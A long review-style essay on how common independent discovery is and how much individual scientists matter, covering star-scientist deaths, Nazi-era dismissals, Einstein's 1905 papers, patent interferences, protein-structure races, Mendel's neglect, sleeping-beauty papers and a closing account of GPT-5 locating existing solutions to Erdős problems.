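In 2019 Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Fons-Rosen studied what happened to the fields of 452 star scientists after they died. The stars' collaborators published much less in those fields. Scientists who had never worked with the star published about 8 percent more, drew on different earlier research, and were disproportionately likely to write highly cited papers. These outsiders had apparently hesitated to challenge the star, especially where the star's allies controlled journals and grants.

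These results complicate both views of invention. The stars were valuable to the people around them, but they also kept others out, so a field's loss was smaller than the collaborators' loss. The outsiders did not write the papers that the star would have written. Their success shows that a field can find another good direction, but it doesn't show that others would have made the star's discoveries.

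The Nazi government dismissed Jewish scientists and political opponents from German universities in 1933. Fabian Waldinger used the dismissals to study the people who stayed. Doctoral students in mathematics whose departments had lost eminent professors were less likely to publish their dissertations and to become full professors. Established physicists, chemists and mathematicians were no less productive after losing colleagues in their own department, even very distinguished ones.

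Contact may still be important despite this finding. An established scientist may talk mostly to specialists at other universities, in which case losing a colleague next door matters little. The finding agrees with the studies of star scientists' deaths, in which working on the same problems mattered more than working in the same building. It counts against any theory that being near clever people is enough to make a researcher more inventive.

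The dismissals still hurt departments as a whole. Waldinger later compared them with Allied bombing and found that losing a tenth of its scientists reduced a department's output four times as much as losing a tenth of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but the effects of the dismissals lasted for decades. Losing a star scientist did the most damage, because stars attract other good scientists.

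Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that American inventors took out 31 percent more patents in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States, compared with the fields of other German chemists. Most of the increase came from people who were new to those fields. An able person can therefore increase invention well beyond their own output, but only if others have a chance to learn from them.

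### A few people with most of the output

Individuals' unequal output is the biggest difficulty for a theory that gives them little weight. In 1926 the statistician Alfred Lotka counted papers in chemistry and physics and found that the number of authors with *n* papers was roughly proportional to 1/*n*². For every hundred people who wrote one paper, about 25 wrote two and one wrote ten. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, the rule implies that 61 percent of authors write only one, while the 6 percent who write at least ten produce 45 percent of all papers.

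In 1957 the physicist William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, offered an explanation of how modest differences in ability can produce large differences in output. Publishing a paper requires several things, such as finding a good problem, recognising a result, and persisting after criticism. He supposed that there were eight of these and that their effects multiply. Someone who is 50 percent better at each will then produce 1.5^8, or about 26, times as much.

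Those differences need not be inborn. A scientist who has early success gets a better laboratory, more students and more invitations, which lead to more papers. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have will receive more. A count of papers can't separate this effect from talent, and it gives a routine paper the same weight as a great one.

### Einstein in 1905

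Albert Einstein is the hardest case for the population view, because he seems to have done so much alone. He published his theory of special relativity in 1905, while he was a clerk in the Swiss patent office in Bern. Henrich told Patel that Einstein was better connected than his job suggests.

Einstein and a few friends discussed books in a group they called the Olympia Academy. According to Henrich, their reading covered all the major ideas that went into special relativity, including the idea that time might be relative. At the patent office, Einstein examined devices for synchronising clocks along railways, so he had to think about how long a signal takes to travel. In France, the mathematician Henri Poincaré arrived at the same equations at almost the same time, though he interpreted them less radically. Henrich concludes that the ideas were circulating and that Einstein was well placed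 to combine them.

The argument is strongest on redundancy, since Poincaré's work is documented. It is weaker on the patent office, because very few of Einstein's reports on applications survive. Inventors did apply for many clock patents in those years, but historians can't show which applications he read or what he took from them. Maurice Solovine and Conrad Habicht, who were also members of the Olympia Academy, read the same books and did not discover relativity, so the reading cannot be the whole explanation.

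Patel asked how the theory explains the rest of that year. Besides special relativity, Einstein published a paper proposing that light comes in separate packets of energy and another explaining Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. He also derived the equivalence of mass and energy. Henrich replied that Einstein was obviously special but had spent the second half of his career resisting quantum mechanics, where his intuitions misled him.

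Einstein's 1905 papers differ in how easily others could have made the same discoveries. The Australian physicist William Sutherland also published the central formula for the diffusion of small particles in 1905, and Marian Smoluchowski in Poland independently worked out a theory of Brownian motion, which he published in 1906. The theory of Brownian motion was therefore a multiple discovery, as was special relativity. Einstein's idea that light comes in packets had no comparable second discoverer. In 1913 Max Planck, whose work had inspired the idea, still treated it as a mistake that his colleagues should forgive. Of the 1905 discoveries, it is probably the one physicists would have waited longest for without Einstein.

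Henrich also thinks that others would have found general relativity, Einstein's later theory of gravity, because Einstein worried that someone would beat him to it. Einstein's closest rival was the mathematician David Hilbert, who worked on the equations after hearing Einstein lecture about them in the summer of 1915. Hilbert's work shows that someone else could finish the theory once Einstein had explained the problem, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone else would have started on it.

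Einstein thus resembles Merton's Kelvin, whose discoveries took many other people to duplicate. It took a French mathematician and physicists in Australia and Poland to duplicate even the two of Einstein's 1905 discoveries that were multiples. The population view can explain why the parts were available and why others came close, but it explains less well why one person combined so many of those parts in a single year.

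### Children who grow up near inventors

Talented people also need some reason to start inventing. Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues (2019) linked patents to tax records for 1.2 million American inventors. Children with parents in the top 1 percent by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families with below-median incomes. Differences in mathematics scores at about age eight explained less than a third of the gap.

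Much of the rest seems to come from growing up around inventors. Among adults in Boston, those who grew up in Silicon Valley were especially likely to patent in computing, and those from Minneapolis, a centre for medical devices, were more likely to patent in that field. Girls were more likely to invent in a particular technology if they grew up where women already did, but the number of male inventors made no difference to them. Good schools or general ability could explain why a city produces many inventors, but would not explain such specific patterns. Some of these children may have followed a parent or family friend into a job, so the exposure could have worked through hiring as well as through ideas.

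High mathematics scores also greatly raised the chance that a child from a rich family would become an inventor, but they did far less for a child from a poor family. This suggests that ability and exposure to inventors are complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more useful. However, rich families also give their children money and better schools, and the figures cannot separate the effects of those advantages from the effect of contact with inventors.

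The flight study is consistent with this. Cheaper travel helped most when strong scientists worked in weak departments, because they had the most to gain from colleagues elsewhere. Shockley's model implies this complementarity because it multiplies eight factors to get a scientist's output. If access to other people's ideas is one of those factors, halving it halves everyone's output, so someone who produces 26 papers loses 13, while someone who produces one loses half a paper.

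In Henrich's story of the Geniuses and the Butterflies, social contact almost replaced cleverness, but only for spreading an existing invention. Studies of star researchers, émigrés and children suggest that well-connected populations gain more from exceptional people than isolated ones do when creating new inventions.

Bell and colleagues estimate that the United States would have four times as many inventors if women, minorities and children from poorer families invented at the same rate as white men from rich families. If λ in the semi-endogenous formula is 0.5, four times as many inventors would produce only about twice as much invention, because some would duplicate one another's work.

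## How common independent discovery is, 1974 to 2025

The early lists of multiples can't show how often two people have the same idea, because nobody counted the discoveries made only once. The 148 multiples that Ogburn and Thomas listed would be about half of all inventions if there were 300 in total, but only about one in 700 if there were 100,000. To estimate a rate, researchers need something close to a census of ideas, collected without regard to whether anyone repeated them.

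Researchers who estimate how common independent discovery is also have to say whether their rate is a share of discoveries or of projects. Suppose scientists complete 100 projects, and two of them reach the same result while the rest all reach different ones. They have made 99 discoveries, and about 1 percent of these are multiples, but 2 percent of the projects reached a result that another project also reached. Published estimates use both kinds of share, so a twofold difference between them may come only from that choice.

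### Scientists whose rivals published first

For *Competition in Science* (1974), the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 American mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists in the spring of 1966. Sixty-three percent said that another scientist had published their discovery first at least once in their careers, and 16 percent said this had happened more than once.

Clancy estimates a rate per project from another of Hagstrom's questions. When the survey arrived, 1.2 percent of respondents had already been scooped on their current project. If they were halfway through on average, and the risk is constant, scientists are scooped on about 2.5 percent of projects before finishing them. At that rate, a scientist who works on 40 projects has a 64 percent chance of being scooped at least once, which is compatible with the career figures. The estimate is probably low, because scientists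 who had already dropped a project after a rival published would not have counted it as current.

Structural biology comes closest to a complete count of independent discoveries. Researchers in the field work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and journals require them to deposit each structure in a shared database before publication. Each deposit stays secret until the paper appears, usually two to six months later. If two teams deposit structures of the same protein before either becomes public, neither can have copied the other's published result.

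Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5 percent. Clancy's figure of 2.9 percent for this field is a project's chance of losing a race, not the share of proteins that two teams solved. That share is harder to calculate because many deposits are follow-up work on a protein whose structure is already known. The database contains about 30,000 groups of similar proteins, so 1,611 races would be roughly 5 percent of them. In the simple Poisson model, 5 percent corresponds to an *m* of about 0.1, compared with 0.85 for Merton's collection.

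In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its X-ray data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public that June and Leiden's in August, and the Leiden team wrote that the two structures were essentially identical. Without the Irvine team, the structure would have become public about two months later.

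Hill and Stein's count leaves out some multiples. They dropped races in which the two structures became public less than two weeks apart, because they were studying what scientists lose by coming second. Their main count also covers only the last few months of a project. Among teams that had recorded when they collected their data, 979 lost a race after depositing, and another 1,778 lost one between collecting their data and depositing. If that proportion holds throughout the database, roughly 8 percent of projects lost a race after collecting their data. Some of the 1,778 used the winner's structure to finish their own, so not all of them would have succeeded alone, but teams that gave up before depositing left no record.

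Merton argued that scientists' fear of rivals was a sign that most discoveries are potential multiples. To check that fear against actual outcomes, Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine having just completed a very promising project and to estimate the chance that a rival would beat them to publication. The average estimate was 27 percent. The actual chance was 8 percent in the most comparable part of the database, which covers work good enough for *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*. The biologists may have defined a competing paper more loosely, but their fear is a poor measure of how common multiples are.

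### Matching papers by their words and citations

Few fields have a database like this, so other researchers have looked for duplicate ideas in published papers. For *Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (2020), Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues searched 6,456 papers by people interested in that field for technical words that were new to the collection. Clancy reports that 3,488 new words appeared between 2007 and 2011 and were used again in at least one later year. Of these, 197, or 5.6 percent, were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Clancy thinks 2 to 3 percent is closer to the truth, because one author may have used the new word in several papers.

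For a stricter test, Painter and colleagues kept only the words that appeared in every later year. Five of these entered the field through several papers at once: *metabolites*, *chromatin*, *triglyceride*, *epigenome* and *exome*. Of the 22 papers that introduced them, 19 shared no authors with the others and didn't cite them. All five words were already in use in other fields, so the study measures how often people independently bring the same idea into a field. That is one form of recombination, but two papers that mention triglycerides for the first time don't necessarily report the same discovery.

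Michaël Bikard, a management scholar, used citations instead. Scientists who accept that two papers made the same discovery tend to cite them side by side. As he explains in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he searched PubMed, a medical database of 29.3 million papers, for papers that others repeatedly cited in this way and found 10,927 pairs. The papers in those pairs make up less than 0.1 percent of the database, but that percentage is a poor measure of how common independent discovery is, because nobody knows how many papers in PubMed could have qualified. Both papers in a pair needed at least five citations, and at least three of the papers citing them together had to be available in full.

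A newer method gives each paper a position in a mathematical space, based on the papers around it in the citation network, and looks for pairs with nearly the same position. R&D World reports that among highly cited physics papers, 64 of the method's 80 candidate pairs were genuine simultaneous discoveries. The method misses papers with few citations, and it can't match discoveries by communities that never cite each other. Citation methods therefore share some of the old lists' bias toward successful discoveries.

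### Duplicate patents

Until March 2013, the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, not the first to apply. When two parties claimed the same invention at nearly the same time, the patent office held a proceeding called an interference, as it began to do with Bell and Gray. In *The Paper Trail of Knowledge Spillovers*, Ganguli, Lin and Reynolds (2020) collected all 1,329 interference decisions that the office's board made available for 1998 to 2014. Clancy divides that number by the 6.3 million successful applications from the corresponding years and gets a rate of 0.02 percent, about a hundredth of the rate in science.

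An interference is a very narrow kind of multiple, because two pending applications normally had to be filed no more than three months apart and make substantially the same claims. In 2017 the board decided that the Broad Institute and the University of California had not claimed the same invention in their work on CRISPR, a technique for editing genes. A list like Ogburn's would probably still have counted CRISPR as a multiple.

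Even the inventors in these cases were not always fully independent. In one case, a team at Allergan in Irvine, California, and Larry Blake, who ran a small company in the same city, both found that an electrical discharge strengthens the bond between an artificial eye lens and the struts that hold it in place. Blake had recently been a consultant at Allergan on a different project, and an Allergan employee testified that the research department had no secrets at the time. Ganguli and colleagues found that interfering inventors were 1.4 to 4 times as likely to live in the same area as comparable pairs of inventors. This fits the view that people have the same idea because they have the same materials to work with.

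Rejected applications give a higher rate. Christopher Cotropia and David Schwartz studied 1.4 million American patents issued between 1999 and 2007. Over roughly the following decade, examiners cited 14 percent of them as a reason to reject a later application as not new. Many of the later applicants had only claimed too much and could fix the problem by narrowing their claims. Clancy therefore uses another study, in which examiners rejected 56 percent of applications at some point for lack of novelty and 32 percent never became patents. Even if all those failures were due to lack of novelty, only 57 percent of the novelty rejections (32 divided by 56) ended the application. Applying that share to the 14 percent, he concludes that inventors repeat at most about 8 percent of patented inventions within a decade.

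Clancy puts little weight on this figure. It could be too high, because some rejected applicants had seen the earlier patent and tried to get around it. It could also be too low, because other inventors searched the records, found that someone else had already had the idea, and stopped work. A change in the law gives some idea of how much publicity matters. In 2000 the patent office began to publish most applications after 18 months instead of waiting until it granted a patent. Sonja Lück and colleagues found that earlier publication reduced applications that overlapped with pending ones by only 5 to 15 percent.

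### 190 major inventions

Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, found a far higher rate by looking only at important inventions. He took about 190 inventions from 1800 to 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline of inventions with a profound and lasting effect on history, then searched the history of each for other people who had worked on it independently. The timeline's editors had not chosen the inventions for being multiples, so he could use the list to estimate how common multiples are, at least among inventions this important.

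He found some kind of independent effort for 105 of the 190, or 55 percent. In 72 cases, or 38 percent, at least two people had succeeded or come close. The other 33 had only a plausible earlier description or a serious attempt that fell short. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, patented an idea similar to the transistor in 1926, though almost certainly no one could have built the device with the materials of the time. Wilhelm Ostwald tried to make ammonia with high pressure and a metal catalyst, the approach that later worked for Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch.

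The proportion was similar for electrical, chemical, mechanical and medical inventions, and changed little over time. Successes and near successes may have become less common in the twentieth century, but the numbers for each decade are too small to be sure. Potter generally accepted historians' claims that two inventors had worked independently. He also made many judgements about what counted as the same invention or a serious attempt, so 38 percent is a better guide to redundancy than 55 percent.

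Lemley goes much further in his article on the myth of the sole inventor, writing that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that "almost all of them are invented simultaneously or nearly simultaneously" by independent teams. Potter's count doesn't support that claim. He found no independent effort for 45 percent of the inventions he studied, even when he included descriptions and failed attempts.

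John Howells and Ron Katznelson published a critique of Lemley's article that disputed his accounts of individual inventions. Such details can decide whether a case counts as a multiple. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of hardening rubber, but Potter excluded Hancock because he apparently began only after examining a sample of Goodyear's rubber. Potter also excluded Peter Durand, who seems to have simply taken Nicolas Appert's method of preserving food and patented it in England.

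### Why the estimates differ so much

| Evidence | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Patent interferences | Nearly simultaneous, identical claims | 0.02% |
| Hagstrom's survey | Projects that lost a race | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures | Finished projects that lost a race | 2.9% |
| Evolutionary medicine | New words from several papers in one year | 5.6% |
| Patents used to reject others | Repeated within about ten years | at most 8% |
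| Potter's inventions | Two or more successes or near successes | 38% |

Part of the gap arises because the methods cover different lengths of time. In an interference, the rivals usually had to apply within three months of each other, while Potter counted rivals who were years apart. Inventors in England and Scotland made more than 30 attempts to build a mechanical reaper between 1786 and 1831. If someone else has a 3 percent chance of making a discovery each year, the chance over 16 years is 39 percent, about the same as Potter's figure. However, many of his inventors were much closer together than that. Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce, for example, both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

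The estimates also differ in how alike two inventions have to be to count as a multiple. Potter's multiples include the steam turbine, because Gustaf de Laval invented one in 1882 and Charles Parsons another in 1884. These were different types of turbine, and a patent examiner might well have accepted both, so Schmookler's objection to the early lists applies here too.

The most interesting explanation is that important problems attract more people. Protein structures that were part of a race received an average of 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for other structures. Citations come after the discovery, so they can't show what drew the teams to it. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) therefore estimated each protein's importance from information available before anyone began work on it. More promising proteins attracted more competition, and teams finished them faster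 but did poorer work. Clancy notes that the most popular group of proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as a typical one.

Other fields show the same pattern. Hagstrom found that the most cited scientists were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, even after allowing for how many papers they had published. Cotropia and Schwartz found that examiners were more likely to use a patent to reject a later application if the patent was valuable, as judged by its citations and whether its owner kept paying to renew it.

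Fame may exaggerate the difference, because historians search for forgotten rival inventors of the telephone but not of a minor improvement to a pump. Potter admits that a similar study of lesser inventions would be difficult, since hardly anyone writes about them. The protein data don't have this problem, because the database records obscure structures as carefully as famous ones. Important discoveries are more often multiples in those data too.

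### Twenty years without the discoverer

The rates describe how often a second person makes a discovery at about the same time. To estimate redundancy, Clancy asks what would happen if the first person gave up. If someone else has a probability *p* of making the discovery in any given year, the chance that nobody has made it after *t* years is

(1 − p)^t

If an idea has a 3 percent chance of being discovered each year, the chance that it is still undiscovered after twenty years is 0.97^20, or 54 percent. At 10 percent a year, which Clancy suggests as a possible figure for important work, the chance is 12 percent. The same formula gives the time it takes for discovery to become more likely than not.

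| Chance per year | Undiscovered after 20 years | Years until the odds are even |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 85% | 86 |
| 2% | 67% | 34 |
| 3% | 54% | 23 |
| 10% | 12% | 7 |

The first row uses Clancy's upper limit for patents, 8 percent per decade. On these figures, losing the actual discoverer could delay an ordinary discovery by decades, but would probably delay an important one by no more than ten years.

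The calculation assumes that a project takes a year, so a 3 percent chance of losing a race on a project is also a 3 percent chance per year. If projects take two years, the chance that an idea with a 2 to 3 percent risk per project stays undiscovered for twenty years rises to between 74 and 82 percent. For protein structures, the calculation may instead overstate the chance of a twenty-year wait, because the 2.9 percent covers only the last few months of a project. If 8 percent of projects lose a race over about two years, that chance falls to 43 percent.

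The formula also assumes that the chance stays the same from year to year. It could rise as related knowledge accumulates and the missing discovery becomes easier to see, or fall if scientists move on to other subjects.

Finally, it gives every idea the same chance of discovery. As in the Poisson model, uneven chances leave more ideas undiscovered. If half the ideas have a 6 percent chance each year and the other half have none, the average is still 3 percent, but 65 percent of ideas will be undiscovered after twenty years instead of 54 percent.

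Clancy concludes that the loss of any one person is fairly unlikely to change the main lines of science and technology, but could change the details. He thinks the greatest risk is to ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people would be looking for them. Potter doubts that this risk is large, because his list has a high rate of multiples even though it includes inventions, such as electrical induction, whose value people recognised only later. He calls this evidence weak because nobody has divided the list into inventions that looked important beforehand and those that didn't.

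### Science on two sides of a war

Rivals normally stop working on a problem when they hear it has been solved, so rates of simultaneous discovery can't show directly how often others would have made the same discovery over the following decades. Wars and political divisions come closer to an experiment because they can cut research communities off from each other. If discoveries are highly redundant, the separated communities should go on finding much the same things.

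In a 2018 study, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger examined how the First World War affected science. After the war began, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and scientists from the two sides largely stopped meeting at conferences. The share of citations that went to the other side's papers fell by 85 percent. The researchers also translated the titles of papers into English and measured how similar their topics were. Before 1914, American papers were about as similar to the closest papers from Germany and its allies as to the closest ones from the United States. The two sides' topics then grew further apart every year until the war ended. They stopped diverging once journals were circulating again, but did not fully regain their earlier similarity.

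This counts against the idea that science follows one path regardless of who works on it. But governments on each side also had different wartime needs, which could have made research diverge even if the journals had arrived on time. The separation lasted only a few years, and titles show what people worked on, not whether they would eventually have found the same results.

The Cold War separated Soviet and American mathematicians for much longer. George Borjas and Kirk Doran described in 2012 how far mathematics in the two countries had diverged. From the 1930s Andrey Kolmogorov built a school in Moscow that made important advances in probability. His student Vladimir Arnold solved a famous problem posed by David Hilbert and founded symplectic topology. American mathematicians did much less in these areas than the size of their community would suggest. When contact resumed, they began to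 cite Soviet work much more often. Persi Diaconis, a mathematician at Harvard, had been stuck on a problem for twenty years and had asked everyone in America who might be able to help. He then asked a Soviet mathematician and learned that Soviet mathematicians had already done a great deal of work on such problems.

Diaconis's experience also fits the experiments on partly connected groups, in which separate teams develop different things and gain when they meet. But Borjas and Doran found that the new contact had little effect on the total number of papers American mathematicians wrote or on how often others cited them. The most important Soviet results may have crossed the border anyway, or Americans may have found them independently. Clancy suggests testing this by taking the 100 most cited Soviet papers that never reached the West and looking for American papers with the same results.

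## Discoveries made only once or recognised late

Some correct results have lain unused for decades, and some discoverers have been decades ahead of every rival. Neither should happen if discoveries are always within reach of several people at once. But a few famous cases don't show that discoveries usually depend on one person, because some long waits would occur by chance. Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity 34 years before anyone rediscovered it. If every discovery had a 10 percent chance of rediscovery each year, the figure Clancy suggests for important work, about 28 in a thousand would still go that long without being rediscovered. At 2 percent a year, half would. So it matters how common long waits are, and whether they have causes other than chance.

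### Mendel and the botanists of 1900

Mendel, a monk in Brno, crossed pea plants that differed in one visible trait, such as round or wrinkled seeds. The seeds of the first generation were all round, but wrinkled seeds came back in the next generation, about one for every three round ones. This ratio would follow if each parent passed on one of two alternatives at random. Mendel published his results in 1866. Over the next 34 years a few authors mentioned the paper, but none saw its main point.

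In the usual story, the three botanists of 1900 (the Dutch Hugo de Vries, the German Carl Correns and the Austrian Erich von Tschermak) each found the same pattern, then searched the literature and learned that Mendel had found it first. Historians have doubts about all three. *Johann Gregor Mendel* says that de Vries published first and mentioned Mendel only in a footnote, and suggests that he was not truthful about the sources of his knowledge. Correns wrote that he had believed his result was new, but *Bicentennial of Gregor Johann Mendel's birth* says he had come across Mendel's paper by 1896. Tschermak's claim is the most controversial, and *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* names only two rediscoverers, leaving him out.

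Kroeber thought that three botanists' rediscovery of Mendel's work in 1900 showed that the discovery had become inevitable. His argument is much weaker if one of the three had already read Mendel and another's claim is doubtful. The botanists also did more than repeat Mendel's work, since they formulated the laws of inheritance that now carry his name, which he never did.

Mendel was only partly isolated, though isolation is a common explanation for the neglect of his work. The journal had a small circulation, and he stopped his research after he became an abbot two years later. But *The Full Breadth of Mendel's Genetics* describes his letters to Carl Nägeli, one of the most important botanists of the century and the person best placed to see why the pea results mattered. Ten of these letters survive. Correns had been Nägeli's student, so Mendel was two steps away from one of his rediscoverers,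 but the idea didn't spread through that connection.

Mendel made his discovery 34 years before anyone else, but biology before 1900 would have been almost the same without him because nobody used his results. The absence of a discoverer can therefore delay a discovery by decades while hardly delaying its effects.

### Premature and postmature discoveries

In 1972 the molecular biologist Gunther Stent, in *Prematurity and Uniqueness in Scientific Discovery*, proposed a different explanation for such neglect. He called a discovery premature if no series of simple logical steps connects it to what scientists already accept. In 1866 biologists knew of nothing in the cell that could correspond to Mendel's units of heredity, but by 1900 they had watched chromosomes divide.

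Stent's main example was Oswald Avery's 1944 finding that DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently change another, which implied that genes are made of DNA. Geneticists discussed the result widely, but Stent says they could do little with it. When leading geneticists surveyed their field in 1950, only one of 20 essays gave Avery more than a passing reference. Chemists had long believed that DNA repeated the same four units in a fixed order, so it seemed no more able to carry information than starch. Erwin Chargaff then showed that the proportions of the units differ between species. When Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found new evidence for DNA in 1952, geneticists accepted it within months.

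On this account, a discovery is premature when the idea it needs to be combined with doesn't exist yet. However, at least one person could use Avery's result straight away. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg heard about it as a student at Columbia University, and it sharpened his interest in whether bacteria exchange genes. In 1946, he and Edward Tatum showed that they do. Whether a discovery is premature therefore seems to depend partly on who hears of it and what else they are working on.

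Stent also applied his test to his own time. Psychologists had reported that extracts from trained animals could transfer memories to untrained ones, and few neurophysiologists had bothered to check, because nothing they knew about the brain could explain it. Stent suspected that the reports were false. He thought scientists were often right to ignore premature claims, and he quoted the chemist Michael Polanyi, who agreed even though his own theory of how gases stick to solids had been ridiculed during the First World War and was not rediscovered until the 1950s. Historians remember the premature claims that turned out to be true, so ignoring premature claims looks like a worse mistake in hindsight than it was at the time.

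Some discoveries come later than they could have. Zuckerman and Lederberg (1986), in *Postmature scientific discovery?*, call a discovery postmature if scientists already had the methods to make it and would have understood it. Their example is Lederberg's own discovery of genetic recombination in bacteria, which was technically possible by 1908, 38 years before he made it. Bacteriologists believed that bacteria reproduce only by splitting, and had named them "fission fungi". They also mostly studied disease, while geneticists studied larger organisms, so the question fell outside the usual work of both groups.

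Network theories predict this kind of gap, because two communities had the parts and nobody combined them. But the discovery was also harder than it looks in retrospect, because with the techniques of 1946, only 5 percent of strains of the bacterium *E. coli* would have shown any exchange of genes. Someone who tried one strain in 1908 would probably have found nothing.

### Sleeping beauties

Researchers have used citations to search systematically for neglected discoveries. In 2004 the bibliometrician Anthony van Raan coined the term *sleeping beauty* for a paper that receives few citations for years and then many. He described each one by the length of its sleep, its average number of citations during that period, and its number of citations in the following four years.

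The number of sleeping beauties depends on the citation thresholds used to define them. In *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), van Raan counted 989,205 physics papers that were uncited in their first five years. Only 52 of them, about one in 19,000, averaged at least five citations a year over the next two years. Using different thresholds, *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) estimates that about one in a thousand papers with few or no early citations becomes a sleeping beauty.

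Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, avoided fixed limits by giving every paper a score, the *beauty coefficient*:

B = Σ (ℓ_t − c_t) / max(1, c_t), summed from t = 0 to the peak year

Here c_t is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, and the peak year is the one with the most citations. On a graph of citations against time, ℓ_t is the height in year *t* of a straight line from the publication year to the peak. Each term is the gap between that line and the actual citations, divided by c_t or 1, whichever is larger.

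Suppose a paper has no citations from year 0 to year 9, then peaks at 20 in year 10. The line rises by 2 a year, so the gaps are 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18 in year 9, then 0 in year 10. Every divisor before the peak is 1, so B is the sum of the gaps, 90. If the paper had gone uncited for 20 years before reaching the same peak, B would be 190. If it had received two citations a year during the original ten years, B would be 40.5.

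Ke and colleagues calculated B for 22.4 million papers in the natural and social sciences. They found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and other papers, because the scores are continuous and become steadily rarer as they rise. Chance doesn't explain the highest scores. When they randomly reshuffled the citations among physics papers, keeping each paper's total, no score exceeded 30, whereas some real physics papers scored more than 1,000.

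They concluded that sleeping beauties are not exceptional, but this depends on how high a score one has in mind. The top 1 percent of papers starts at a B of about 33. A paper that nobody cites for ten years and that then gets eight citations in one year would qualify, with a B of 36. The thousand highest scores, about one paper in 22,000, start at 318. Some of these papers slept for most of a century:

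| Paper | Published | Awoke | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freundlich, on adsorption in solutions | 1906 | 2002 | 11,600 |
| Hummers and Offeman, on making graphite oxide | 1958 | 2007 | 10,769 |
| Pearson, on fitting lines and planes to data | 1901 | 2002 | 3,978 |
| Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, on quantum mechanics | 1935 | 1994 | 2,258 |

Physics, chemistry and mathematics produced the most sleeping beauties. Multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature* and *Science* also ranked high, and statistics and medicine had more than earlier studies had found.

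Researchers in other disciplines often rediscovered neglected papers. For about 80 percent of the thousand highest-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from outside the paper's own field. In 1977 Wayne Zachary published a study of friendships in a karate club that was splitting in two. It went almost unnoticed for about 30 years, until network scientists began to use its data to test methods for finding groups in networks. Citations of the paper on graphite oxide began to rise sharply three years after physicists first isolated graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, which chemists can make from graphite oxide. Both papers became useful when other people developed ideas that could be combined with them.

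Citations are an imperfect measure of neglect. Physicists knew the 1935 paper by Einstein and his colleagues well, and Niels Bohr published a reply the same year, but few people needed to cite it. The study also left out papers with no citations, which made up more than a third of the database and may include important discoveries that are still unrecognised.

### How far ahead a lone discoverer was

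A discovery recognised late may still have had rivals, and one made only once may have had none or, as Merton thought, several who stopped when they saw the result in print. One way to estimate how much longer a discovery would otherwise have taken is to look at what the closest rivals were missing. Stent did this for the structure of DNA, which James Watson and Francis Crick published in 1953. He knew the scientists working on it and thought that without Watson and Crick the delay would have been short, with several people finding parts of the answer over months or years. One person might have seen that the molecule is a double helix, another how its two strands bond, and a third which units pair up, while others published wrong structures.

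This method works only when there were close rivals. Charles Babbage's 1837 design for a general-purpose mechanical computer is one of the best candidates for an idea far ahead of its time, as it came about a century before Alan Turing worked out the theory of such machines. But Babbage never finished building it, so his long lead, like Mendel's, made little difference.

The chance of a discovery can also be estimated from how long it had been possible before someone made it. In 1899 the mathematician Frank Morley found that if each angle of any triangle is divided into three equal parts, adjacent dividing lines meet at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Greek geometers could have understood this 2,000 years earlier. If the chance of finding it had been more than 0.15 percent a year, the chance of such a long wait would have been less than 5 percent. At 0.15 percent a year, the world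 would have needed another 460 years for an even chance of finding it without Morley.

The same calculation for gene exchange in bacteria, with its 38-year wait, gives a chance of at most 7.6 percent a year and a delay of at least nine years. Both estimates of the delay are probably too long. There were far more mathematicians in 1899 than in ancient Greece, and interest in bacterial genes was growing quickly by 1946. People also pick such cases because the wait was long, which makes the chance of discovery look smaller than it was.

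### Forgotten answers to Erdős's problems

Some results go unrecognised because the people who need them can't find them. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems across papers and letters, and other mathematicians' solutions are just as scattered. In 2023 the English mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting the problems on a website. Listing a problem there as open roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched for a published solution without finding one.

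Howlett (2026), in *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math*, reports that in October 2025 the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney noticed an open Erdős problem that looked too easy. He asked ChatGPT, which found a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke of OpenAI then used GPT-5 to search for answers to all the open Erdős problems. They found existing solutions to ten, including the first.

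OpenAI's vice-president for science, Kevin Weil, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation", because the model had found existing papers that solved the problems. Weil deleted the post. Mathematicians had looked for some of these answers and missed them, so Olson (2025) undervalues the search in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check* by dismissing the result as answers scraped off the internet.

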